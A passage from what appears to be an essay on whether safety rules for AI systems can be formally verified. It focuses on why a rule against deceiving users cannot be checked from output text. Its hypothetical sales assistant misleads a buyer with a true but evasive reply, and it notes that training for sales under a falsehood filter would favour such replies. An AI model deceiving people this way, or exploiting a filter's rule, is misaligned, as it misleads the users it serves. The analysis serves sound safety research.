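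With enough such evidence, engineers can justify the claim that the car will very probably stop short of a stationary obstacle as long as the grip is at least what they assumed, though another car may still hit it from behind.

### "Do not deceive the user"

The argument's first premise fails for the rule against deceiving people. Deceiving people means, roughly, leading them on purpose to believe something false. A formula for deception would have to refer to the user's beliefs and the system's aims, and neither appears in the output text.

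Simpler rules miss part of what people mean. Suppose an AI sales assistant may make only true statements. A buyer asks whether a used car has ever crashed, and the assistant replies that it passed its safety inspection last month. The reply is true but leads the buyer to think there was no crash. The rule would also forbid bedtime stories, which deceive nobody even though they are false.

Another option is to forbid the system from saying anything it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, in discussing harmful advice, that verifying a rule about a system's beliefs requires a reliable way to extract them, which is difficult for a black-box model. They say that a rule against lying raises similar issues. Even a perfect way to read beliefs would not help in the used car example, because the assistant's reply contains nothing it believes to be false.

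Training can make the problem worse, just as an agent can learn to exploit a shield's rule. If training rewards the assistant for sales while a filter blocks false statements, it will favour true statements that mislead buyers.

A designer could instead choose a rule strict enough to prevent deception without defining it. For example, the assistant might only be able to display the car's full repair history. This would prevent the evasive reply, but also most helpful ones, and the history may be incomplete.

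Some narrow rules are still worth enforcing because, like the drug list, they remove particular errors. A program can check that every quotation matches its source word for word, or that every price matches the database. But to find out whether the assistant deceives people, researchers would have to ask buyers what they believe about the car after the conversation and compare their answers with the car's history.
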